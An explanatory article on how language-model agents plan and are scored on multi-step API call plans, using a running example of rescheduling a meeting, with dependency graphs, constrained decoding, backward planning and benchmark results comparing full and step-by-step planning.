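# How Language-Model Agents Plan Multi-Step API Calls, and How to Score the Plans

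## What an API call plan is

An API call plan is a list of function calls that a language model writes to fulfil a user's request, in which some calls use the results of earlier ones. The model chooses the functions, fills in their arguments and orders the calls, and other software then runs them. In a typical case, a user asks to move a meeting and gives only its name and a time. To change an event, a calendar program needs its identifier, so one call has to find the identifier before another can move the meeting.

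An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that a program offers to other programs. For example, a program can use a calendar by sending it a message with a function's name and some values, and it gets structured data back, whereas a person would use the calendar's buttons and grid of days. Most web services have APIs in the REST style, which Song, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RestGPT*, call the de facto standard. A program sends a web request, such as GET to read or POST to create, to an address that stands for one resource, and receives JSON, a text format with named fields. Each function offered this way is called an endpoint. People who work on language models mostly say "tool", which here means the same thing.

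For a language model an API is "just another language to learn", as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. The model learns it from the API schema, a machine-readable description of one tool: its name, its purpose, its parameters with their types and, sometimes, the fields it returns. Here is a schema for a tool that looks people up in an address book:

```json
{
  "name": "search_contacts",
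  "description": "Find a person in the user's contacts",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "name": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["name"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "contact_id": { "type": "string" },
      "email": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

The layout follows Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification of a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, in which the output half is optional. OpenAI's *Function calling* lists fields for a function's name, description and parameters, among others, but none for outputs; it advises developers to explain in words what the output represents. This matters for planning because a model can write a whole plan in advance only if it knows that `search_contacts` will return a field named `contact_id`. Otherwise it has to guess the name or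 wait for the first result.

A call is one use of a tool, written as the tool's name with a value for each argument. The model writes the call but "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The application around the model reads the name and arguments from the model's text, runs the matching code, which the model never sees, and sends the result back as more text. Without such an application, the user has to carry out the steps. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes a model that lists steps (open the calendar, send the email) for the user to do by hand. Because a plan is only text until something runs it, the application can also check or refuse it before it has any effect.

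The practice is about four years old. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to alternate written thoughts with actions and to read the result of each action before taking the next. For question answering, the model had three actions: two for looking things up in Wikipedia and one for giving the answer. In June 2023, Song and colleagues connected models to the real APIs of a film database and of Spotify. On Spotify, a request for a playlist of three songs by one singer took four calls. The same month, OpenAI built function calling into its models. According to its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), it had trained them to recognise when a request needs a function and to answer with JSON that fits the function's parameters. A few weeks later, in *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) used that feature to produce chains of calls over 16,464 web APIs.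 Each data source still needed its own connector, and in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) Anthropic offered one open standard to replace these connectors. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026).

### The running example

A user writes to an assistant: "Move my meeting with Dana Reyes to Friday at 3 pm, find a room, and email her the new time." The application adds that today is Monday, 7 December 2026. The calendar holds one meeting with Dana. The model has six tools:

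| Tool | Purpose | Required parameters | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_contacts` | Find a person in the user's contacts | `name` | `contact_id`, `email` |
| `list_events` | Find the meeting with a contact | `attendee_id` | `event_id` |
| `find_room` | Find a free room | `start` | `room_id` |
| `update_event` | Change a meeting's time and room | `event_id`, `start`, `room_id` | `status` |
| `send_email` | Send an email | `to`, `body` | `status` |
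| `search_directory` | Find an employee in the company directory | `name` | `employee_id`, `email` |

Five of the six tools are enough to fulfill the request. The sixth, `search_directory`, is a distractor tool, meaning one that seems to fit the request but isn't needed. Like `search_contacts`, it takes a name and returns an email address and an identifier. But the calendar in this example identifies people by their contact identifiers, so the `employee_id` that `search_directory` returns is the wrong value for `attendee_id`. Both are strings, so a type check alone would not catch the mistake.

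The reference plan, meaning a plan that people have accepted as correct and against which they compare others, has five calls:

```
c1  search_contacts(name = "Dana Reyes")
c2  list_events(attendee_id = $c1.contact_id)
c3  find_room(start = "2026-12-11T15:00")
c4  update_event(event_id = $c2.event_id,
                 start    = "2026-12-11T15:00",
                 room_id  = $c3.room_id)
c5  send_email(to   = $c1.email,
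               body = "Our meeting is now on Friday 11 December at 3 pm.")
    after c4
```

Expressions that begin with a dollar sign are output references. `$c1.contact_id` stands for whatever `c1` will return in the field `contact_id`, and the executing software substitutes the actual value when the plan runs. An output field and the parameter it fills can have different names. Here `contact_id` fills the parameter `attendee_id`, and the model has to work out from the descriptions that one supplies the value for the other.

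Notations differ, but the idea is the same. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of such linked calls, gives each call a label and uses references like `$var_1.result$`. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) allows paths into a longer result, such as `$j.events[0].id` for the ID of the first event in a list. The example would need such a path if Dana had several meetings. Outside research, the OpenAPI Initiative's *The Arazzo Specification v1.1.0* defines a file format for sequences of API calls, with references like `$steps.loginStep.outputs.sessionToken`. People can write these files by hand.

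### What has to come before what

A dependency is a relation between two calls in which the second has to wait for the first. The example has five:

```
+-------------------- email --------------------+
|                                               v
c1 --contact_id--> c2 --event_id--> c4 - - - -> c5
                                    ^
c3 ------------ room_id ------------+
```

The four solid arrows are data dependencies, where the later call needs a value from the earlier one. The dashed arrow from `c4` to `c5` is an order-only dependency, which carries no value but ensures that no email announces a change that failed. "After c4" therefore has to mean after `c4` has succeeded, because an executor that only waits for `c4` to finish would send the email even if the change failed.

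A drawing like this is a dependency graph. Its arrows never form a loop, since a call cannot depend on its own result. *PowerDAG* (2026), which describes a system for analysing electricity grids, specifies that each node is an individual call, so a plan may use the same tool twice without creating a loop.

Depth is the number of calls on the longest chain of dependent calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. Answering takes four calls but has depth 3, because the Google lookup can run in parallel with the other two lookups before the comparison. In the meeting example, the longest chain is `c1`, `c2`, `c4`, `c5`, so the depth is 4 and the software needs at least four rounds, however many calls it can run at once.

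The graph also fixes which orders are valid. `c1`, `c2`, `c4` and `c5` form a chain and can stand in only one order among themselves. `c3` needs nothing from any other call and may stand anywhere before `c4`, which leaves three places for it:

- `c3`, `c1`, `c2`, `c4`, `c5`
- `c1`, `c3`, `c2`, `c4`, `c5`
- `c1`, `c2`, `c3`, `c4`, `c5`

Removing the dashed arrow raises the number of possible orders to eleven. In eight of them, the email goes out before the meeting is moved.

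The plan therefore has to state the order-only dependency rather than leave it to the position of the calls in the list. The executor in *Small agents should know what their tools do* builds its graph from the output references and from conflicts over a shared resource, as when one call writes something that a later call reads. It then runs the calls level by level. If the calendar and the mailbox count as separate resources, those rules would put `c1` and `c3` in the first level, `c2` and `c5` in the second and `c4` in the third, so Dana would get the email while the program was still looking for the meeting.

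The danger remains even if the model waits for the identifiers, because it may write `c4` and `c5` together in one turn after seeing the results of the first three calls. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) examines this case in LangGraph, a library for building agents, whose standard component starts all the calls of a turn at the same time. With simulated tools of unequal speed, effects took place out of order, but the component returned the results in the original order in all 33 turns with several calls, so someone reading the log would have seen nothing wrong. No reordering occurred when the tools were equally fast, so a test with dummy tools of equal speed would miss the fault.

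Researchers distinguish similar kinds of dependency but name them differently. *ParaAgent* (2026) separates three cases: a later call needs a value from an earlier one, a later call needs something the earlier one created or changed, and the order is merely usual. *AgentSkiller* (2026) makes nearly the same division: a profile lookup needs the `customer_id` that a search returned, a sensitive operation requires a prior login, and shoppers typically view an item before adding it to the cart. The first case is a data dependency, the second is an order-only dependency, and the third is not a dependency. Most people would look Dana up before looking for a room, but a plan that reverses the order is just as good.

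The dashed arrow in the example fits none of these classes neatly. The request makes the order binding, because the email is true only if the update went through. A judge who saw only the two schemas would probably call the order a habit, since `send_email` works whether or not the meeting has moved. So schemas alone do not reveal every order-only dependency, and whoever writes the reference plan has to decide which ones the request implies.

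Graphs built directly from schemas have a related weakness. In part of its benchmark, *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) links two tools when the output type of one matches the input type of the other. By that rule, `search_directory` and `search_contacts` both link to `list_events`. For everyday services such as shopping and web search, it links tools by order instead, and the 40 tools have 1,560 such links, one for every possible ordered pair. Such a link shows that one tool may follow another, but not whether it must.

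Tool designers can change which dependencies appear in a plan. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol has no sessions, so a shop's server can no longer use the connection to track which basket belongs to which user. The recommended design is a `create_basket` tool that returns a `basket_id`, which the model then passes to `add_item`. The plan now shows a data dependency between the two calls, where previously the link was hidden in session state.

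### The plan and the record of the run

Running a plan leaves a record of the calls the software actually made and what each returned. Otani and colleagues keep the two apart: the plan is a sequence of calls, and the run produces a trajectory of actions and observations. For the meeting, the record might look like this:

```
1  search_contacts(name = "Dana Reyes")
     -> contact_id "ct_481", email "dana@example.com"
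2  list_events(attendee_id = "ct_481")
     -> event_id "ev_907"
3  find_room(start = "2026-12-11T15:00")
     -> error: service busy
4  find_room(start = "2026-12-11T15:00")
     -> room_id "rm_12"
5  update_event(event_id = "ev_907",
                start = "2026-12-11T15:00", room_id = "rm_12")
     -> status "ok"
6  send_email(to = "dana@example.com",
              body = "Our meeting is now on Friday 11 December at 3 pm.")
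     -> status "sent"
```

The record has six calls where the plan had five, because the room service failed once and the application tried again. Real values have replaced the output references, so the record no longer shows explicitly which calls depend on others. It also doesn't show that the order of calls 5 and 6 matters while the order of calls 2 and 3 is accidental.

Some of the lost structure can be recovered. *TraceCompiler* (2026), a paper on turning records of past runs into reusable workflows, accepts a dependency only if a value in the later call traces back to the earlier call's output and could not have come from anywhere else, including the user's own words. The value "ct_481" passes this test. Dana's email address would fail if the model had also called `search_directory`, because both lookups return the same address. The method would then report the dependency as suspected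 and impose no order. The test cannot find order-only dependencies, because they leave no value to trace.

A grader with the plan can check every reference and dependency before anything runs, but cannot know whether the meeting moved. That requires the calendar's reply, which is in the record. A grader using the record also has to decide questions that don't arise with the plan, such as whether the second `find_room` call counts as a mistake. When the model chooses each call only after seeing the previous result, there may be no written plan to grade, only the record.

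## How a model turns schemas into linked calls

A language model takes in and produces text, so the application first puts the tool schemas into the prompt as text, ahead of the user's request. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template that the company's service fills in to do this. The template begins with a statement that the model has tools for answering the user's question, followed by instructions for formatting a call, the tool definitions as JSON, and any instructions from the developer. OpenAI puts the definitions into the system message, the part of the prompt that sets the ground rules, in a syntax it has trained its models on.

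For the meeting, the model receives six JSON blocks like the one for `search_contacts`, today's date and the user's sentence. It has to infer from names and descriptions that `search_contacts` comes before `list_events`, because the order isn't given. This is why Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. The descriptions in the running example are too short by that standard. An `attendee_id` could be a contact's identifier, an employee's identifier or an email address. Adding the sentence "Takes the `contact_id` that `search_contacts` returns" would make clear which one it is.

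Developers can also add example calls. Anthropic's API accepts them in an optional `input_examples` field and rejects any that do not fit the schema. An example such as `{"attendee_id": "ct_105"}` would show the model what a contact identifier looks like, but not where to get one. OpenAI suggests examples mainly to fix recurring failures and warns that they may worsen the performance of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

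### Searching a large catalogue

Schemas take up room in the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the definitions for a typical set-up with five connected services, including GitHub and Slack, use about 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model does any work. The model also gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 tools. Both laboratories therefore let developers leave most definitions out of the initial prompt and give the model a search tool that loads the ones it needs.

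In Anthropic's version, the model writes either a text pattern or an ordinary query. The service compares it with the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments, and loads up to five matches unless the model asks for more. OpenAI's *Tool search* recommends sorting tools into groups called namespaces. At first, the model sees only each namespace's name and description. If a tool isn't in a namespace, the model sees that tool's name and description from the start, so the search mostly saves the space its parameters would take.

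Planning is harder because a request rarely mentions all the tools it requires. The user asked to move a meeting, find a room and send an email. Searches for "meeting", "room" and "email" return `list_events`, `update_event`, `find_room` and `send_email`. They don't return `search_contacts`, whose description is "Find a person in the user's contacts" and whose only argument is `name`. That tool returns an email address, but Anthropic does not list return fields as searchable. The model learns that it needs a lookup only after it reads the `list_events` schema and finds `attendee_id`. Searching for "attendee_id" then returns only `list_events`.

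Now the model has four suitable tools but no valid value for two of their parameters. It could search again for "person" or "contact", which would work. It could ask the user, who may know Dana's address but won't know her calendar identifier. Or it could write "Dana Reyes" into `attendee_id` and continue. No warning appears, because every search so far has returned results. OpenAI lists this risk as a drawback of deferred loading, which "depends on finding the relevant tool".

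A developer can reduce this risk by never deferring the lookup tools. Anthropic advises keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded, and a tool that turns names into identifiers is a good candidate even if users never ask for it. A developer can also include the return fields in the tool's description: "Returns an email address and a `contact_id`, which calendar tools take as `attendee_id`." Searches for "email" and "attendee_id" would then both find the tool.

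### Writing the calls

The model generates a call one token at a time, each based on the prompt and the tokens before it. For `c2`, it generates `list_events`, then the parameter name, then the value. It learned to do this from examples of requests, schemas and calls.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) show how much such examples matter in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*. They trained several small models on Hermes, a collection of synthetic conversations with tool definitions, calls and results, and tested them on API-Bank, a benchmark in which most requests need a single call. Training raised Llama-3.2-3B's share of correct calls from 0.3% to 68.5%, and the share of its answers that a program could read as a call from 0.3% to 99.7%. So the training fixed the format almost completely, but nearly a third of the answers were well-formed calls that were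 wrong.

Choosing the right tools and writing complete calls turn out to be quite different in difficulty. Song, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing*, scored them separately on 729 questions from ten fields such as banking and aviation. The prompt held all the functions of the field, as many as a hundred. One prompt asked only for function names in the right order, the other for full calls with arguments:

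| Model | Names only, all questions | Full calls, all questions | Names only, hard questions | Full calls, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9% | 71.1% | 61.1% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.2% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 7.0% |

The 85 hard questions are those in which some arguments depend on the results of earlier calls. GPT-4o's score of 38.8% may still be too high, because the benchmark uses a placeholder for these arguments and leaves them out of the strict comparison. A plan that takes the wrong field from the right call can therefore still pass.

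Song and colleagues then split the CallNavi task into two prompts. The first asks for function names, and the second supplies only the schemas of the chosen functions and asks for the calls. When GPT-4o chose the functions and Gemma 2 wrote the calls, the share of fully correct calls rose from 18.1% to 59.5%. When Gemma 2 did both, the share was 56.6%, so most of the gain came from splitting the task rather than from using a better model to choose functions. Accuracy improved less on hard questions. Gemma 2 got 34.1% of them right whichever model chose the functions, which was still below GPT-4o's single-prompt score.

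These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would score higher. The method is still useful for building a planner today, because scoring names and full calls separately shows whether to work on the tool descriptions or the arguments.

### What constrained decoding guarantees

Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the likely ones. With constrained decoding, the software first turns the schemas into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings count as valid calls. At each step, it rules out every token that could not continue a valid call. Developers turn on constrained decoding by adding `strict: true` to a tool's definition. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says that the arguments will then fit the schema and that the tool's name will be one of those supplied. Without constrained decoding, a model might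 write `"two"` where a booking system needs the number 2.

The schema for the plan's second call requires one string parameter, `attendee_id`, and allows no others. The correct value is "ct_481".

| What the model might write | Grammar | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| `get_events(attendee_id = "ct_481")` | Blocks it: no such tool | No |
| `list_events(name = "Dana Reyes")` | Blocks it: no such parameter | No |
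| `list_events(attendee_id = 481)` | Blocks it: a number, not a string | No |
| `list_events(attendee_id = "Dana Reyes")` | Allows it | No |
| `list_events(attendee_id = "ct_999")` | Allows it | No |
| `list_events(attendee_id = "ct_481")` | Allows it | Yes |

Once the model has opened the quotation marks, the grammar allows almost any text. It accepts "ct_999", an invented argument (one found neither in the request nor in any earlier output), as well as the real identifier. The grammar also does not help the model choose the right tool, because `search_directory` and `search_contacts` are both valid names.

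Strict mode may even prevent a useful error. In this mode, OpenAI requires developers to mark every parameter as required and to let optional ones be null. If a parameter accepts only strings, a model that has begun the call cannot leave it out. A model that lacks an identifier might omit it in ordinary mode and trigger an error the application could catch, but in strict mode it has to write a string, which will look fine even if it is wrong. The model therefore has to look up the value or ask for it before starting the call.

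A schema can rule out more false values if it lists the permitted ones. For example, after `search_contacts` returns, an application could offer a version of `list_events` that accepts only "ct_481". If the application already has a value, OpenAI suggests that the developer remove the parameter and pass the value in code.

In the laboratories' standard interfaces, the application sends back each result before the model writes a call that needs it, so the model writes real values. When the model writes the whole plan beforehand, it uses output references such as `$c1.contact_id` instead. These references are strings, so a strict schema would block them where a parameter must be a number. Where a parameter is a string, the schema would accept even a misspelt reference such as `$c1.contcat_id`. A planner that writes references therefore needs its own schema, which allows either a value or a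 reference in each place, and a short program to check that each reference names an earlier call and a field that this call returns.

### Giving every parameter a source

In a correct plan, the value of every required parameter comes from one of four places:

- the request, including context such as today's date
- a default that the tool or the application defines
- the output of an earlier call
- the user's answer to a question

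The simplest way to check this is to start from the actions that the user asked for and work backwards. For the meeting, these are `update_event` and `send_email`:

```
update_event
  event_id  <- list_events.event_id
                 attendee_id <- search_contacts.contact_id
                                  name <- request: "Dana Reyes"
  start     <- request: "Friday at 3 pm", plus today's date
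  room_id   <- find_room.room_id
                 start <- request: "Friday at 3 pm", plus today's date

send_email
  to        <- search_contacts.email   (call already in the plan)
  body      <- request: the new time
```

To change the event, the plan needs an `event_id`, which is not in the request. `list_events` returns one but needs an `attendee_id`, which is not in the request either. `search_contacts` returns an `attendee_id` and needs only a name, which the user gave, so that branch is complete. The other branches are shorter. The five calls have eight required parameters in all. Four get their values from the request, and the other four get theirs from earlier outputs, shown as solid arrows in the dependency graph.

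The trace also shows where a planner has to make a judgement. For `attendee_id`, it has to avoid the distractor, `search_directory`. For `to`, either lookup would give the right address, but `search_contacts` is already in the plan, so a second lookup would be unnecessary. The planner can also take `start` from the right source but get the value wrong, for example by reading "Friday" as 18 December.

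A planner can also rely on a parameter's default value or ask the user for a value, though this request requires neither. If `find_room` had a `duration` parameter with a default of 60 minutes, the plan could omit it. If the user had written only "Move my meeting with Dana to Friday", no tool would return the hour the user has in mind, so the planner would have to ask. Models differ in how readily they ask. In mid-2026, Anthropic recommended its Opus model for ambiguous requests because it asks for clarification when needed, and warned that its smaller Haiku models may infer missing parameters.

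The trace does not show the order-only dependency between `update_event` and `send_email`, so the planner has to add it separately.

These requirements define a correct plan but don't explain how the model arrives at it. The model normally writes `search_contacts` before any text about the calls that will use its result. A developer can run the same check on the finished plan regardless of what happens inside the network while the model writes it.

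### Asking the model to plan backwards

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Chain*, turned the backward trace into a procedure. An ordinary program runs it and asks the model only small questions:

1. The program shows the model the request and the available tools, and asks which tool should come last.
2. It looks up that tool's required parameters. For each one, the model gives a value from the request, the name of a tool that could supply the value, or nothing.
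3. For each tool that the model named, the program repeats step 2.
4. Where the model gave nothing, the program asks the user.

When every parameter has a value, the program runs the calls in forward order.

With GPT-3.5, Reverse Chain got 92.06% of the plans right on 1,550 synthetic requests that needed 2.93 calls on average. The best competing prompt, which included worked examples with explanations, got 87.16%, and ReAct, which alternates thoughts and actions, got 70.06%. On the 59 most deeply nested requests, the gap to the best alternative was wider, at 86.44% against 71.18%. The test was fairly easy, though, because the prompt contained only the tools that the request needed, so the model didn't have to rule out irrelevant ones. GPT-4 graded the plans, and its verdicts correlated with those of human graders at 89% on a sample of 200.

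Two variations show that working backwards is not enough by itself. In one, the model filled in the parameters one at a time. Accuracy dropped to 74.19%, and for a flight "from London to Los Angeles" the model entered London as both origin and destination. In the other, the model first looked for each value in the request without seeing the tools, and chose a tool only if it found nothing. Accuracy fell to 38.71%. Asked to help Jack book a meeting room, the model entered "Jack" as the `person_ID`. If it had seen the lookup tool, it could have chosen that instead. A model has much the same problem with "Dana Reyes" if its search missed `search_contacts`.

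Further evidence comes from CallNavi, a test with many irrelevant functions in the prompt. Song and colleagues adapted the backward procedure for its hard questions. GPT-4o's share of correct names rose from 61.1% to 89.4%, and its share of correct full calls rose from 38.8% to 72.9%. The smaller GPT-4o mini gained the same 28 points on names, from 56.4% to 84.7%, but its share of correct full calls rose only from 36.4% to 48.2%. It usually chose the right functions but still often failed to write the full calls. The test had only 85 questions, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

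The procedure requires extra model calls and would need some changes to fit the running example. Step 1 calls for a single final tool, but the user wants two things done. Zhang and colleagues suggest splitting requests with several independent aims and running the procedure on each aim. However, moving the meeting and emailing Dana are not independent. Both runs would call `search_contacts`, so a program would have to merge the duplicates, and neither run would show that the email has to wait for the update.

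### Graphs of which tools fit together

A developer can work out some of the possible links before any request arrives. A tool graph has an arrow from one tool to another if the first returns something that the second can use. It includes every possible link, whereas a plan's dependency graph includes only the links used in that plan.

How useful the graph is depends on the rule for drawing arrows. The running example has six tools and therefore 30 ordered pairs. Suppose that all their fields are plain strings:

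| Rule for an arrow | Arrows | Of the four data links in the plan, it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Output and input have the same type | 30 | 4 |
| Output and input have the same name | 2 | 2 |
| Output and input mean the same thing | 5 | 4 |

Matching by type links everything to everything. Matching by name finds `event_id` and `room_id` but misses the links from `contact_id` to `attendee_id` and from `email` to `to`. Matching by meaning finds the plan's four links and one more, from `search_directory` to `send_email`, which is possible but not used in this plan. But a person or model has to read the descriptions and decide which fields mean the same thing, and a mistake there would affect every later plan.

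A program can use a good tool graph to recover `search_contacts`, which the search missed. After the search finds `list_events`, the program follows the arrows backwards from it and also loads any tool that can supply an `attendee_id`. If the arrows were drawn by type, this step would load the entire catalogue.

The graph can also shorten the list of tools in a backward search. Zhang and colleagues do a simple version of this by narrowing the candidates for a missing argument by type, such as time, date or string. This works well for times but poorly for identifiers, which are usually strings. Developers who control their schemas could give identifiers more specific types, such as "contact identifier", and get most of the benefit of matching by meaning without a separate graph.

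### Training for composition

Prompts and graphs leave the model unchanged. In August 2026, Popescu and colleagues tested whether a looped model is better at composing calls than an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its stack of layers once. A looped model passes it through the same layers several times before writing the next token, so it does more computation with the same number of parameters.

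The first comparison was between Ouro, a family of models looped from the start, and ordinary Qwen3 and Llama models of similar size. In the second, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B were each compared with a version that earlier researchers had converted into a looped model. All of these models were given the same further training on the Hermes conversations. The reference points were Qwen3 and Llama models that their makers had already tuned to follow instructions.

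The tests included the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where a request may need several calls but none uses another's output, and NESTFUL, where later calls do use earlier outputs. For NESTFUL, the table gives the share of plans that produced the right final answer when run:

| Model | BFCL, one call | BFCL, several calls to one function | BFCL overall | NESTFUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
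| Llama-3.2-1B, Hermes training | 29.8% | 14.0% | 21.4% | |
| The same, looped | 43.5% | 31.0% | 32.9% | |
| OLMo-2-1B, Hermes training | 59.2% | 14.5% | 39.1% | |
| The same, looped | 55.0% | 26.5% | 41.8% | |
| Ouro-2.6B (looped), Hermes training | 92.3% | 83.0% | 86.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, Hermes training | 94.3% | 2.5% | 56.7% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, maker's version | 93.0% | 87.5% | 90.9% | 29.2% |
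| Qwen3-8B, maker's version | 95.5% | 91.5% | 93.6% | 34.5% |

Ouro's large lead over the Qwen3-4B with the same Hermes training is misleading, because that Qwen model handled single calls well but failed almost entirely when a request needed several. Its maker's version of the same model had no such problem, so the Hermes training evidently did not suit it. Ouro loses to the makers' versions on BFCL but beats them on NESTFUL, the one test with linked calls. It beats even the 8B Qwen model there, which has about three times as many parameters, although the 8B model reproduced the complete reference sequence more often (24.6% of the time, against 20.4% for Ouro).

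The converted models make a fairer comparison because the models in each pair start from the same original. For both Llama and OLMo, looping roughly doubled the score on tasks that required several calls to one function. The gains were much smaller when the model also had to choose among functions, from 5.0% to 6.0% for Llama and from 12.5% to 14.5% for OLMo. But the conversion involved some training, so the models in each pair differ in more than the loops.

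Popescu and colleagues therefore ran the same models again, changing only the number of loops. On NESTFUL, more loops generally meant more correct answers for both Ouro models and for the converted Llama, though the Llama stayed far behind. This is good evidence that the loops help these models, but it doesn't show that a looped model beats the best ordinary model using the same amount of compute. Ouro can also decide token by token when to stop looping. With that setting, the larger Ouro model matched its four-loop score on NESTFUL while using fewer loops on average.

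One of their examples shows what the extra loops can change. The request was to turn a list of integers into a string and then normalise the string. After one loop, the smaller Ouro model called a function that did not exist and left out the second call. After two loops, it wrote both calls, but the first still named a function that did not exist, and the second referred to the first call's output as `$var1.result$`. After three, it named both functions correctly and wrote the reference as `$var1.output_0$`. They chose such examples as illustrations and do not present them as typical.

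### When nobody has documented the return fields

The name `result` was a sensible guess. NESTFUL draws its tools from mathematics problems and Python code. In the specifications that Basu and colleagues print, a mathematics tool returns a field called `result`, and a Python tool returns one called `output_0`. A model cannot infer the right name from the request, so it has to read the tool's specification, which in NESTFUL lists the output fields.

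Many real schemas do not describe what a tool returns. From such a schema for `search_contacts`, the model can learn that the tool finds a person, but not whether the identifier is in `contact_id`, `id`, `contactId` or `contacts[0].id`. The model will tend to favor names that were common in its training data, but it is still guessing. If the chosen field does not exist, the executor can at least stop with an error. But if the tool returns both an `id` for the address-book entry and a `contact_id` for the person, `$c1.id` resolves to a real value that identifies the entry instead of the person.

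OpenAI's ordinary function definition has no place for return fields, but its documentation for a newer feature, *Programmatic Tool Calling*, shows one. With this feature, the model writes programs that call tools, and the documentation gives a stock-checking function an `output_schema` with the names and types of what it returns. For ordinary use, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *API developer functions*, called the field undocumented and said it was unclear whether the model sees it. OpenAI's own example also repeats the return fields in the function's description, which is the safe course because the model certainly reads the description.

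Besides knowing the field names, the model has to know how to write a reference. As far as Basu and colleagues knew, none of the 18 open models they tested had seen NESTFUL's notation in training, so they put worked examples in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 9% of the sequences completely correctly with one example and 29% with three. Granite-20B-FunctionCalling went from 2% to 21%, while GPT-4o stayed at 28%. A low score on linked calls may therefore mean that a model does not know the notation, and a developer should try a few more examples before concluding that it cannot plan.

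Otani and colleagues use a notation without field names, in which `$0` stands for the whole output of the first step. This works if each tool returns a single value or accepts whatever the previous one returned. In the meeting example, `$0` would hold both Dana's identifier and her email address, but `list_events` accepts only the identifier.

Developers can sometimes reconstruct missing documentation. Basu and colleagues had a language model infer the input and output types of the Python functions in their benchmark, then ran the code to check that it worked. For a web service, a developer can call each read-only tool once and record the fields it returns. Tools that send or delete things are harder to test safely.

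## Planning every call first or one call at a time

A model that does not know a tool's return fields can call the tool, read the result and only then write the next call. Working this way throughout is step-by-step planning. In full planning, the model writes every call before any of them runs. Otani and colleagues define both in one notation, where `q` is the request, `a` a call, `o` the result of a call and `π` the model:

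```
Full planning:            (a_1, ..., a_T) ~ π(q)
Step-by-step planning:    a_t ~ π(q, a_1, o_1, ..., a_(t-1), o_(t-1))
Replanning after call k:  P'  ~ π(q, a_1, o_1, ..., a_k, o_k)
```

The sign `~` means that the model generates the term on the left from the inputs in the brackets. In full planning, the inputs are only the request and the tool descriptions. In step-by-step planning, they also include every earlier call and result.

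The third line lets full planning recover from a failed call. If call `k` fails, the software stops and the model writes a new plan, `P'`, for the remaining work. At that point, the model has the same information that a step-by-step planner would have. So the two policies differ mainly in how often the model reads results, which is after every call in step-by-step planning and only after a failure in full planning.

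### Counting model invocations

For the meeting with Dana, full planning takes one model invocation, in which the model writes `c1` to `c5` with output references. Step-by-step planning takes five invocations, one for each call. If the model may write independent calls in the same turn, it can write `c1` and `c3` together and needs only four invocations, which is the depth of the plan.

Now suppose the address book lists Dana as "Dana Reyes-Holt", and `search_contacts` returns an error suggesting that name. With replanning, the model reads the error and rewrites the remaining calls with the right name. A step-by-step planner corrects the failed call and continues.

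| Policy | Every call succeeds | First lookup fails once |
|---|---|---|
| Full planning | 1 | 1, and the meeting doesn't move |
| Full planning with replanning | 1 | 2 |
| Step by step, one call per turn | 5 | 6 |
| Step by step, independent calls together | 4 | 5 |

These counts leave out the closing message to the user. Step-by-step planning always needs an extra model invocation for that message, because the software can't detect that the model has finished until the model stops calling tools.

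Each invocation also rereads the tool descriptions and all earlier calls and results. If the request and descriptions take B tokens and each call with its result adds r, the five step-by-step invocations read 5B + 10r tokens, while the single invocation in full planning reads B. The difference hardly matters for six short schemas. With the 55,000 tokens of definitions in Anthropic's example of five connected services, step-by-step planning would require reading at least 275,000 tokens, compared with 55,000 for full planning. The difference in price is smaller where a provider charges less for text it has recently processed.

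### A comparison that changes only the policy

Otani and colleagues tested whether this extra reading improves the answers. They gave both planners the same tools, the same ten worked examples and nearly the same prompt, but asked one for "the entire plan" and the other for "one action at a time". Each planner could make up to 30 calls and retry up to eight times after failures, and the full planner replanned when a call failed. They ran every configuration three times with four models.

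Most of the questions required linked lookups in a knowledge base, a database of facts about people, places and works. One asked which film with a television running time under 60 minutes features Taylor Lautner. The rest came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the test bundled up to five of them into one request. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with full planning first and step-by-step planning second:

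| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.8 / 87.0 |
| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 79.9 |
| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 74.9 / 57.7 |
| HotpotQA, bundled | 57.2 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 54.5 / 51.9 |

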